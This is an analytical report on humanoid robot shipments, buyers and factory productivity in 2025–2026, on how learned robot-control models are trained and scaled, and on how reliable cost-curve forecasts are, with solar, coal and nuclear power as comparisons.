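Estimates of worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025 range from about 13,000 to 18,000. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 and its Shanghai rival AgiBot slightly over 5,000. UBTech, a Shenzhen company that focuses on factories, shipped about 1,000. The American start-ups Figure AI and Agility Robotics shipped perhaps 150 each.

For the first half of 2026, the highest count is more than double the lowest:

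| Organisation counting | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | over 30,000 by Chinese makers |
| A Chinese national industry body | over 40,000 from China |

ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three of these counts. IDC's count comes from Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), and the highest comes from 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Different definitions probably explain some of the gap, since Unitree excludes wheeled robots with two arms from its figures and others include them. Growth was very fast on any count, and IDC's total was more than five times that of a year earlier.

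TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) shows how little of this market American companies have. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) gives later figures from Counterpoint. More than 16,000 robots were shipped from July to September, about three-quarters of them by AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech, which brought the total for the year so far to over 38,000.

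If the fourth quarter matches the third, about 54,000 humanoids will ship in 2026, slightly fewer than the number of cobots shipped in 2025. Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) predicts more than 250,000 shipments in 2030, which would require growth of nearly 50 percent a year after 2026. Shipments are currently growing much faster than that, so the bank's sales forecast could easily prove right.

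### Who buys them

Unitree sells its humanoids mainly to universities and research institutions, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. The power and oil companies that buy from Unitree for inspection mostly use its robot dogs. The Standard's *What is Unitree* reports that the company calls large-scale commercial adoption uncertain.

Entertainment is the other visible market. Sixteen Unitree robots danced on China's televised Spring Festival Gala in 2025, and in the craze that followed, companies rented out G1s for around 10,000 yuan a day, about a tenth of the purchase price. The rentals were very profitable for a while, but they depended on novelty, and rates dropped as more robots became available.

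A third group of buyers wants training data. Chinese local governments have set up centres where people steer humanoids through tasks such as moving boxes and folding clothes thousands of times to produce recordings for AI models. UBTech won a 159-million-yuan order for one such centre in Sichuan in late 2025. The Standard reports that current demand comes mostly from universities and government-backed projects, which suggests that public money funds much of it.

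So buyers' response to falling prices is little evidence of demand for labour. Unitree's humanoid sales grew more than elevenfold from 2024 to 2025, on an annual basis, while its average price fell by 36 percent. If price alone had caused the sales growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 5.5, while economists found 1.54 for industrial robots in Japan. Unitree credits much of its growth in China to publicity from the gala, excitement about AI and government policy.

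Its revenue growth has since slowed, from more than 300 percent in 2025 to 56 percent in the first nine months of 2026, when revenue was 1.817 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AgiBot took in nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, or roughly 206,000 yuan of revenue per robot. The figure was about the same in 2025, so prices may not be falling everywhere.

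### What they do at work

The most detailed factory results come from Figure AI, which ran its robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina for eleven months. The robots picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them in a fixture for welding. Figure reported that by November 2025 they had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts for 30,000 cars, with a placement accuracy above 99 percent. The target was one set of three parts every 84 seconds, or about 43 sets an hour. The reported totals average 24 sets an hour, though the robots may have spent some of the lost time waiting for the line. Figure aimed for no human interventions during a shift but did not publish how many there were.

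This was real production work over a long period, which no earlier general-purpose robot had done, but the amount was small. At $30 an hour, 1,250 hours of a worker's time costs $37,500, much less than the engineers' time must have cost. The forearm, which was densely packed with motors and cables, failed more than any other part.

The logistics company GXO pays to use Agility's Digit robots, which carry plastic totes at a warehouse in Georgia. Agility announced in November 2025 that its robots there had moved 100,000 totes since mid-2024. That is about 280 per working day, which a person moving one every 30 seconds would finish in less than two and a half hours.

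The most useful measure of productivity comes from UBTech, whose chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the *Financial Times* that the Walker S2 was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. Even working two shifts a day, it would do at most one worker's job, while the payback in Du and Isayama's chart depends on it doing two workers' jobs. Korus calculated that a $16,000 robot would be worth buying if it were just over 5 percent more productive than a person doing the same job. Robots at that price now exist, but no maker has shown that one is that productive.

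Homes are harder for humanoid robots. 1X, a start-up in California, began taking orders for its $20,000 NEO in October 2025. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it, NEO took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, and a person controlled it remotely the whole time.

A simple calculation shows why cheaper robots haven't led to more productive use. Suppose a $25,000 humanoid lasts three years and runs 4,000 hours a year. It costs about $2 an hour, which is also Roland Berger's projection. Now suppose it works at 40 percent of a person's speed and needs some attention from a worker who earns $30 an hour:

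| Case | Cost of one worker-hour of output |
|---|---|
| Human speed, no attendant | $2.08 |
| 40% of human speed, no attendant | $5.21 |
| 40% speed, one attendant per four robots | $23.96 |
| The same, with the robot at half price | $21.35 |
| The same at full price, with one attendant per eight robots | $14.58 |

Halving the robot's price saves $2.61, while halving the human attention it needs saves $9.38. In a factory where labour costs $7 an hour, the robot that needs a quarter of an attendant's time would still lose money, because it would cost about $9.60 per worker-hour of output. Repairs, charging and replacing worn-out hands would add to these costs.

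Before the latest price cuts, IDTechEx's *ヒューマノイドロボット 2025-2035年* argued that interest could increase at around $20,000 if humanoids could also move goods efficiently and do basic picking and placing. Prices have since reached that level and buyers are interested, but inadequate performance on these tasks still holds back factory sales.

Cobot prices fell slowly, and small factories never bought the robots in the expected numbers. Humanoids have become cheap quickly and sold well, but mostly to the same kind of customer that bought Rethink's Baxter. Lower prices have led to sales, but the link between sales and useful work is weak.

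### Failures, a bubble warning and trade barriers

K-Scale Labs, a California start-up, offered an open-source humanoid at the low price of $8,999 but failed to raise enough money to manufacture it. In November 2025 it cancelled orders and began refunding deposits. In China, OneStar Robotics broke up in October 2025, about five months after its founding. Aldebaran, the French maker of the talking robots Pepper and Nao, went into receivership in June 2025, and a Chinese company bought its assets.

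These failures came during an investment boom. Bain's *Humanoid robots at work* reports that funding for humanoid start-ups grew from about $308 million in 2020 to $1.1 billion in 2024. In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokeswoman for China's economic planning agency, warned of a bubble. She said the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries, and that very similar products could flood the market and squeeze out research.

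Investors soon regained interest. Unitree offered a tenth of its shares in August 2026 to raise about 6.1 billion yuan, valuing the company at roughly 36 times its 2025 revenue. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes overwhelming interest, but Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that funding for Chinese makers has cooled.

Trade restrictions could reverse some of the fall in prices. Morgan Stanley found few American alternatives to Asian suppliers for screws, reducers, motors and batteries. When China began requiring export licences for certain rare-earth magnets in April 2025, Musk said the requirement affected Optimus. That September the US Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imported robots threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs. Unitree is exposed to restrictions on both exports and imports,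 since it earned 39 percent of its revenue abroad in the first nine months of 2025 and about a fifth of its materials were imported. An experience curve fitted to Chinese prices may therefore be a poor guide to what an American factory will pay.

### The case that this time differs

Optimists have better evidence for humanoids than they had for cobots or the home robots of the 1980s. Omdia's forecast was too low, whereas most earlier robot forecasts were far too high. Unitree made a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, and with a margin of about 60 percent it could cut prices again without selling at a loss. Androbot and Rethink, by contrast, ran out of money while they were still looking for a market.

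Research customers may also be more valuable than they look, because universities that buy thousands of the same robot can share programs and find uses the maker hadn't thought of, as hobbyists did with early personal computers. As with Topo, better programs can't make up for weak arms or hands that wear out, but researchers now have a cheap, standard body, unlike buyers of the $400,000 PR2.

The best argument that humanoids could raise productivity faster than earlier robots is that the main obstacle has changed. A 1980s household robot had neither the body nor the control system for chores. Today's humanoids can run, recover from a shove and turn somersaults, and makers improve them by training neural networks instead of writing a new program for each movement. If the remaining problem is mostly control, a single advance could improve every compatible robot already sold, and productivity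 could rise much faster than it did for machines that needed an engineer at every site. Unitree tested such a network in its own factory in early 2026, where robots assembled joint motors, but it has not published their speed or error rate.

The productivity figures from UBTech, Figure and Agility mostly date from 2025 or early 2026, so they may understate what the newest robots can do. Shipment numbers don't measure that, but two companies' plans will provide better tests. UBTech is aiming for 80 percent of human productivity in 2027, the end of the period in which Du and Isayama expected factory robots to start paying for themselves. Hyundai plans to use Boston Dynamics' Atlas at its car plant in Georgia from 2028, starting with sorting parts for the assembly line.

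## Robots that learn, and whether AI removes the obstacle

Many AI researchers hope to copy skills from one robot to another like software. They rely on *learned control*, in which a trained neural network, rather than a hand-written program, controls the robot. If one network could control many kinds of robot in many places, most of the engineering that each installation now needs would disappear, and cost forecasts modelled on computing might become accurate for robots.

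Suppose a general control model costs $1 billion to develop. That is $1 million per robot if a thousand are sold, but $1,000 per robot if a million are sold. An integrator's work doesn't get cheaper this way. Robots at work also record data that can improve the model, so each sale could make the next robot more useful as well as cheaper.

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, is trying to build a model that will control "any robot to do any task". One of its partners, which packs e-commerce orders, writes in a Physical Intelligence post that this approach "improves in performance with data scale rather than engineering hours". In The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Carolina Parada, the head of robotics at Google DeepMind, described a similar goal of an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot".

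Experts disagree about how soon this will happen. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that capable humanoid robots were "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Six months later Rodney Brooks, the co-founder of Rethink Robotics, wrote that even minimally dexterous ones would not be profitable for more than ten years.

### How a robot learns to move

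Most of the leading systems are vision-language-action models. Their developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from text and pictures on the internet and can answer questions about an image. It can already pick out a mug in a photograph, so training on robots mainly has to teach it to control the robot's movements.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes Physical Intelligence's model of the same name, one of the strongest models for controlling robots. It combines a vision-language model with a smaller network that produces movements. The model receives images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". The smaller network starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into a plan of 50 small movements, enough for one second on most of the robots. The robot carries out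 15 to 25 of these before making a new plan from fresh images, which happens two or three times a second.

Most training examples come from people who operate robots by remote control while a computer records the camera images and joint positions. The model learns to predict what the operator would do next. But a robot that only imitates can't do better than its demonstrators, and a small error can put it in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make a bigger one.

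Simulation lets developers train a robot's software without using a real robot. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, explains that it works well for flying, walking and backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects. A grip depends on friction and on tiny changes in the object's shape, which are very hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

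Robots can also improve by trial. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used this procedure on an earlier Physical Intelligence model:

1. The robot attempts a task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns from these attempts to predict how far the robot is from finishing.
3. The second network's predictions show which actions brought success closer than expected, and the software labels each action as good or bad accordingly.
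4. The control model trains on all the actions together with their labels. When the robot goes to work, the developers ask the model for good actions only.

Failed attempts therefore become useful training data, and the robot can become faster than the people who taught it.

### What the newest models can do

Training by trial more than doubled the number of tasks robots completed successfully per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final models succeeded at least 90 percent of the time on most tasks. In a test based on a real factory job, the robot folded and labelled a cardboard box within ten minutes in about 90 percent of attempts. Amin and colleagues also had one robot make espresso for 13 hours and another fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

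Willow Garage's PR2 needed about 25 minutes to fold a towel in 2010. In these tests, the robot folded a T-shirt or a pair of shorts within the 200-second limit more than 90 percent of the time. This is a large improvement, though a person folds a T-shirt in a fraction of that time. The researchers mostly compared the robot's speed with earlier models, so their results don't show how close it is to human speed.

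Each of these skills needed its own training. For box assembly, the team ran two rounds of 960 attempts each, which would take 320 hours of robot time at ten minutes per attempt. π0.7 removes much of this work. Without extra training for any single task, it matched the specialised models on espresso, laundry and boxes, and was faster than them on laundry and boxes.

π0.7's most impressive result was transferring a skill to a different robot. The team recorded shirt folding on small, light arms, then tested the model on a pair of larger, heavier UR5e arms from Universal Robots, for which it had no folding data. It succeeded in 80 percent of attempts and changed its grip to suit the larger arms. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience but had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded in 80.6 percent. They worked by remote control, which is much harder than folding by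 hand, but the result is still good evidence that a skill can move between robots like software.

People can also talk the model through a new job. They used a series of spoken-style instructions to teach it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, then trained a planning model on those instructions so that the robot could do the job alone. No one had to record the movements for that task. Performance still drops on unfamiliar work. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90 percent for tasks in the training data, and 60 to 80 percent for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They also say the training data is now so large that they can't always tell whether a task is new.

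Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2 that July. It controls a humanoid's whole body as well as simpler arms, with very uneven results. Most of these figures come from Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, and the one for precise insertion comes from eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*:

| Task | Hardware | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Precise insertion | Two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
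| General picking and placing | Two-fingered gripper | 74.2% |
| Picking up from a shelf | Humanoid | 76.3% |
| Picking up from the floor | Humanoid | 45.7% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five-fingered hand | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five-fingered hand | 36% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Five-fingered hand | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | Five-fingered hand | 40% |

Unscrewing a bulb is forgiving, while screwing one in requires the hand to keep the bulb aligned as it turns.

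There are fewer results from commercial sites. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot at a laundry business worked without human help 92 percent of the time, and that a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour. If a laundry robot needs a person 8 percent of the time, one attendant could look after 12 robots at most, and fewer in practice because two will sometimes need help at once. That would be much better than the one attendant for every four robots in the earlier humanoid example.

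### How quickly more data helps

A scaling law for robots is like an experience curve, but it relates the amount of training data to performance. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* and *UniWAM* both found steady improvement over the range they tested.

*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) fits a power law to the gap between a model's average score and a perfect score of 1. The score rose from 0.28 with no general robot training to 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations and 0.58 with a million. In *UniWAM* (2026), average task completion in unfamiliar conditions rose from 0.35 with 250 hours of robot data to 0.67 with 5,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. The last column below assumes that a power law through each pair of points continues to hold:

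| | Increase in data | Gap to a perfect score | Data needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Diversity All You Need* | 100,000 to 1 million demonstrations | 0.53 to 0.42 | about 1,000 times as much |
| *UniWAM* | 250 to 5,000 hours | 0.65 to 0.33 | about 20 times as much |

The tasks and scores differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but both curves are shallow. On the steeper one, raising average completion from 67 to 90 percent would take about 200 times as much data, or roughly a million hours. This estimate assumes that only the amount of data changes. Better models and training methods could shift the curve, as they have for language models.

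Varied training data helps a robot model handle new tasks more than repetitive data does. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of π0.7's robot data, performance on new tasks dropped substantially more than when they removed a random fifth. A factory that records the same weld a million times therefore adds little to a general model.

Precision is expensive. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) tested three tasks, including putting a peg in a hole, and found that the data fit the relation

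log N = a + b/(P − c)

where N is the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, P is the error the task allows, and a, b and c are constants for the task. As P gets close to c, the amount of data rises extremely fast. Take an invented task for which a and c are zero and 100 demonstrations are enough at a tolerance of 2 millimetres. At 1 millimetre it would need 10,000 demonstrations, and at half a millimetre 100 million. The real constants will differ, and cameras and fixtures can relax the tolerance, but factories often need the kind of precision that is hardest to learn from examples.

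*Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that these laws mostly describe how a model improves before deployment or within one attempt, not how a robot builds up lasting skills at work. This matters for forecasts because the hope that every robot sold will improve the next one depends on lasting learning at work, for which there is much less evidence.

### Goldberg's data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the warehouse robot company Ambi Robotics, expects learned control to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but doubts that it will happen soon. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of remote operation. If data collection continued at that rate, he writes, a general-purpose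 robot would be 100,000 years away.

Other sources of data also have problems. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but precise finger movements are very hard to recover from flat images. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) also finds that simulation needs a lot of real-world data to be reliable. It compares the 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train one language model with the roughly one million recorded episodes in the largest robot datasets. These counts overstate the gap, because an episode contains far more information than a token.

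Goldberg's gap is already closing. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movements, or over 11 years. That leaves a gap of about 9,000 to one. Companies could close much of the rest by paying many people to record demonstrations in parallel. At $20 an hour, 100,000 years of demonstrations would cost about $17.5 billion in wages, plus the cost of the robots. The largest technology companies could afford that, but few others could.

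Robots may also need less data than language models did. A vision-language-action model is built on a model that has already learned from the internet, and it can also learn from video of people. *UniWAM* found that human video began to help once the model had 1,000 hours of robot data, and helped more as the dataset grew. Some of π0.7's knowledge of kitchen appliances may have come from human video, since its robot data contained no examples of the air fryer tasks.

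Ambi's experience supports Goldberg's caution better than the headline number does. Its machines have collected 22 years of data by sorting more than 100 million packages, and they still drop one a few times an hour. The MIT laboratory LIDS puts the same dataset at 200,000 hours, which is twice the size of Xiaomi's but covers a much narrower range of work. Ambi also combines learning with conventional engineering, as Waymo does. Goldberg thinks companies should use such robots for narrow jobs first, then use the data they collect to move into related ones.

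### Brooks and the sense of touch

Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that more data won't help much if it is the wrong kind. He notes that neural networks succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to capture these in a useful form. Speech systems, for example, split sound into short frames and frequency bands that preserve what a listener needs. No comparable technology exists for recording, storing and replaying touch.

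A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin. In a Swedish experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Most companies train humanoids on video or on remote operation with little or no touch information. Brooks agrees with his colleague Benjie Holson that this training works for folding towels, because a robot can fold them with a simple pinch and an error of 1 to 3 centimetres doesn't matter.

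Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who prefer humanoids. But Holson proposed a fair test of the argument, a "Robot Olympics" of 15 tasks that an eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that a fine-tuned model had completed a series of these tasks. π0.7 later did several of the tasks, including turning a shirt inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich, about as well as specialised models. It used camera images and joint positions as inputs and controlled robots with two-fingered grippers.

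So robots can learn many more household tasks without touch than Brooks's argument suggests. They can also be fairly precise, judging by DeepMind's 89.6 percent for insertion with a gripper. The five-fingered results fit his view better. People rely on their fingertips to screw in a bulb or seal a bag, and the robots succeeded at these tasks less than half the time. The lack of touch may not be the only cause, because a hand with 22 joints is also much harder to control than a gripper. The woman whose fingertips were anaesthetised did eventually light her match, which suggests that vision and the remaining sensation can partly make up for the numbness, although the task takes longer.

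Researchers have started to collect the missing data. Brooks describes an MIT device that attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a person's glove, so that one recording captures both the person's movements and the robot's touch readings. *FM-VLA* (2026) adds force-based memory to a vision-language-action model for tasks that depend on contact. If such methods quickly raise the success rates of five-fingered hands, Brooks's forecast of more than ten years will look too pessimistic.

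### The reliability a factory needs

A success rate that looks high in a laboratory can be useless on a production line, because errors accumulate over a long task. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, the robot finishes with probability pⁿ. With 20 steps at 99 percent each,

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so the robot finishes only about 82 percent of the time. The table shows what this means for a robot that attempts one 20-step task a minute, or 480 in eight hours of running:

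| Success per step | Tasks finished | Failures per 480 tasks | Running time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 308 | under 2 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 87 | 5.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 10 | 50 minutes |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | about 1 | 8.3 hours |

If each step succeeded 99 percent of the time, the robot would fail about 11 times per hour of running. If someone needed six minutes to clear each failure, the robot would be stopped more than half the time. To fail only once an hour, it would have to complete about 98.3 percent of tasks and 99.92 percent of steps successfully. In the earlier example of a small factory, even one failure an hour lengthened the payback period from 2.5 years to 3.3. To fail only once per shift, the robot would have to complete about 99.99 percent of steps successfully.

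The success rate a business needs depends on the consequences of a failure. Ambi's figures imply about 500 packages an hour, so three drops an hour would mean a success rate of 99.4 percent. Customers accept this because a worker can pick the package up. A café might tolerate a lower rate. At 90 percent success and 200 seconds per attempt, an espresso robot would spoil a drink about every half hour. A car plant can't accept a failure rate close to that if each failure stops the line.

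By this standard, π0.7's success rate of 60 to 80 percent on unfamiliar tasks is far too low for unattended factory work, and even 90 percent on familiar ones is too low for most production lines. These rates already cover whole tasks, so cutting the failure rate from 10 percent to 0.2 percent means removing 49 of every 50 failures. Training by trial removed about half of the failures on the hardest tasks. If each further round also halved them, the robot would need between five and six rounds, but the remaining failures will probably be rarer and harder to learn from.

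The formula is too pessimistic for a robot that can recover from mistakes. If the robot fails 1 percent of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten failures, its effective success rate per step is 99.9 percent, and it finishes 98 percent of its tasks. Learned control has an advantage over hand-written programs here, because the robot can learn from human corrections how to recover from situations no programmer anticipated. Recovery takes time, though, and most of the failures in the box assembly tests happened because the robot ran out of time.

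### What would be left of integration

Learned control could eliminate much of the programming and some of the fixtures, but not the gripper, the connections to other machines or the safety assessment. Even if it eliminated all the setup work, which ABB put at a third of an industrial robot's lifetime cost, that cost would fall by only a third, far less than the cost of computing did.

AI's larger effect may be to widen the range of work that robots can do. Physical Intelligence's e-commerce partner says packing mixed orders had been impossible to automate because the items, the soft packaging and the workflow vary too much. A model that can handle such work creates demand for robots that cutting the price of conventional arms could not have created.

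Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has offered its latest models through an online beta service, where customers upload data, fine-tune a model and run it on their own robots. This lets them test how far integration costs will fall. Someone still has to record the data, but recording demonstrations takes less specialised skill than programming robots, so it should cost less per hour. If each new customer needs only a few hours of recordings, robot skills will have begun to spread like software, but if most need hundreds, integration will remain a substantial cost at every site.

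## Which features make a cost-curve forecast reliable

Researchers who have tested cost curves on products other than robots find that they forecast costs fairly well. Farmer and Lafond picked a past date, fitted a trend to the previous six years of costs, and extended it by up to 20 years. They repeated this for 53 technologies and every possible starting date, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. Many forecasts were well off, but the errors were about as large as a formula predicts, so a forecaster can know in advance how far to trust a cost curve.

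### How wrong a cost forecast is likely to be

In its simplest form, the formula is

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The error is the natural logarithm of the actual cost minus the natural logarithm of the forecast cost, so a cost twice the forecast and a cost half the forecast are errors of equal size. K is the standard deviation of the yearly change in the logarithm of cost, so it measures how unevenly the cost changes from year to year. τ (tau) is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used to estimate the trend.

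Inside the brackets, τ accounts for the random changes that accumulate before the forecast date, and τ²/m accounts for possible error in the estimated trend. Because τ²/m grows with the square of time, it is the larger term in a long forecast based on a short history.

Solar modules make a good worked example. In 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt of capacity and had been getting about 10 percent cheaper each year. K was 0.15 and m was 33. For a forecast ten years ahead,

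0.15² × (10 + 10²/33) ≈ 0.29

and the standard deviation is the square root of that, or 0.54. The trend alone gives a price of about 30 cents in 2023. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which means dividing and multiplying by about 2.9, so it runs from 10 cents to 87 cents.

That range is too narrow, because unusual years tend to follow one another. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts, and their corrected version gives a range of 7 cents to $1.26. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports an actual 2023 price of about 26 cents in 2020 dollars. The trend forecast was therefore very good, and better than a forecaster in 2013 could reasonably have expected.

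Transistor costs fell less steadily than solar module costs, with a K of 0.24, but they fell by 39 percent a year. Even at the high end of the ten-year range given by the simple formula, the cost is 96 percent lower than at the start. Forecasters in computing could therefore misjudge the rate badly and still be right that computers would get very cheap.

Forecasts of robot prices have much less room for error. Interact Analysis's average price fell by about 3 percent a year from 2018 to 2024, but six yearly changes are not much data for estimating a trend. Farmer and Lafond found that the costs of slowly improving technologies usually fluctuate less from year to year, and the line they fitted suggests a volatility, K, of about 0.045 for robots. The ten-year forecast is a 28 percent fall, with a range from a 54 percent fall to a 14 percent rise.

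### Solar modules, coal and nuclear power

Farmer and Lafond tested only technologies whose costs were already falling. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically clear decline, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. Their results support the claim that an established decline tends to continue, but give no reason to expect a decline in a technology that has not yet become cheaper.

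Nuclear power and solar cells emerged at nearly the same time, but their costs moved in opposite directions. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and a satellite carried solar cells into orbit in 1958. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013, its inflation-adjusted cost had fallen by a factor of about 2,330. Nuclear electricity became more expensive, partly because of the cost of making it safer. For several decades, expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

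Coal prices have fluctuated by a factor of about three, with no long-run trend. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) explains that this is normal for a traded commodity, because traders would profit from any predictable decline in its price until the decline was no longer predictable.

Coal-fired power stations improved like other technologies for a long time. The earliest turned less than 3 percent of the energy in coal into electricity, and by the 1960s the US average was about a third. Construction costs fell from 1902 to 1970, then rose for 20 years, at least partly because of pollution controls. But however little a power station costs to build, it has to buy coal, so its electricity can't cost less than the coal it burns, and the price of coal fluctuates.

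The cost of wind power seems to be approaching a floor too. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the up-front cost of a power plant into the main machine and everything else, such as installation, permits and other equipment. For solar farms, both parts have fallen by about 12 percent a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year, but the other up-front costs of a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades. If these trends continue, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, and wind will cost about $43, still falling toward a floor of about $35.

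The difference between solar and wind may come from the installation work. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, so crews repeat a simple, standard job. Wind turbines became cheaper per unit of power partly by getting bigger, which made them harder to install. Robot integration looks more like wind because each site needs its own engineering.

Robot installations could still become much cheaper even though the arm is a minority of their cost. Solar modules made up a similar share of the investment in a solar farm in 2023, between 22 and 46 percent on Baumgärtner and Farmer's figures. Solar power still became extremely cheap because the other costs fell as well.

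### Why Wright's law and Moore's law agree

Wright's law and Moore's law agree when cumulative output grows at a steady rate, because each year then moves the technology the same distance down its experience curve. In logarithms,

μ = −αr

where μ is the yearly change in cost, α is the exponent in Wright's law and r is the yearly growth of cumulative output. Lafond and colleagues measured the three numbers separately. For transistors, α was 0.849 and r was 0.582, which gives a μ of −0.494, and the measured value was −0.498. For solar modules, the calculated and measured values were both −0.121.

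This result can hold even when production fluctuates a good deal, because cumulative output is a running total and one bad year has little effect on it. For polystyrene, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.36 for output but only 0.15 for cumulative output.

Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law on 51 technologies and gave it a large advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future output exactly. Even so, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, which doesn't use output data.

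Someone forecasting robot sales has no such advantage, because future output is what they are trying to predict. Neither group of researchers included robots, and many of their examples are industrial chemicals from one 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. They also tested only forecasts of unit cost (or price, where cost was missing). They did not check whether lower costs brought in more buyers, or whether the buyers got useful work out of the product. The good results for cost curves therefore don't support adoption forecasts like the ones for cobots.

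Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when a technology's growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at recent growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. At plausible slower growth rates, solar electricity would cost $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Wright's law, compared with $8 under Moore's law.

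Growth in output also explains much of the difference in how quickly solar modules and robots became cheaper. The exponent for solar modules implies a learning rate of 23 percent, within the range of the earlier estimates for industrial robots (16 to 45 percent, depending on how inflation and old robots are treated). But cumulative output doubled about every two years for solar modules and about every eight years for robots. The cost of robots may have fallen by as large a percentage with each doubling, but more slowly over time because factories bought so few.

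A steep learning rate can be a side effect of slow growth, because when output barely grows, even a small saving looks like very rapid learning. In Lafond and colleagues' figures, neoprene rubber has a learning rate of 63 percent, compared with 45 percent for transistors. But neoprene's cost fell by only 2 percent a year, because its output grew so slowly that the cumulative total would take about 46 years to double.

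### A model of design complexity

McNerney and colleagues offer a theory of why learning rates differ. They treat a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost, and simulate improvement by trial and error:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the other components that a change to it would affect.
3. Draw a new random cost for the chosen component and for each one it affects.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, keep the whole change. Otherwise discard it.

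Suppose each attempt to improve a component gives it a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. If the component affects no others and its cost is already down to a tenth of that maximum, one attempt in ten lowers it. If each attempt instead changes three components, each at a tenth of its maximum, only about one in 220 lowers their combined cost, because a gain in one component usually comes with a larger loss in another. Halving all these costs makes the next success half as likely for the isolated component and one-eighth as likely for the group of three.

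Improvements therefore get rarer as a design gets better, and they dry up faster when more parts have to change together. After many attempts, cost follows Wright's law with the exponent

α = 1/(γd*)

where γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component and d* is the design complexity. If a change to any component affects the same number of components, including itself, then d* is that number. If the number varies, d* depends on the bottleneck, which is the component with the worst chance of improving by any route. The total number of components makes no difference in the long run, so a chip with billions of transistors can still improve quickly.

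| γd* | Exponent α | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.33 | about 20% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7% |

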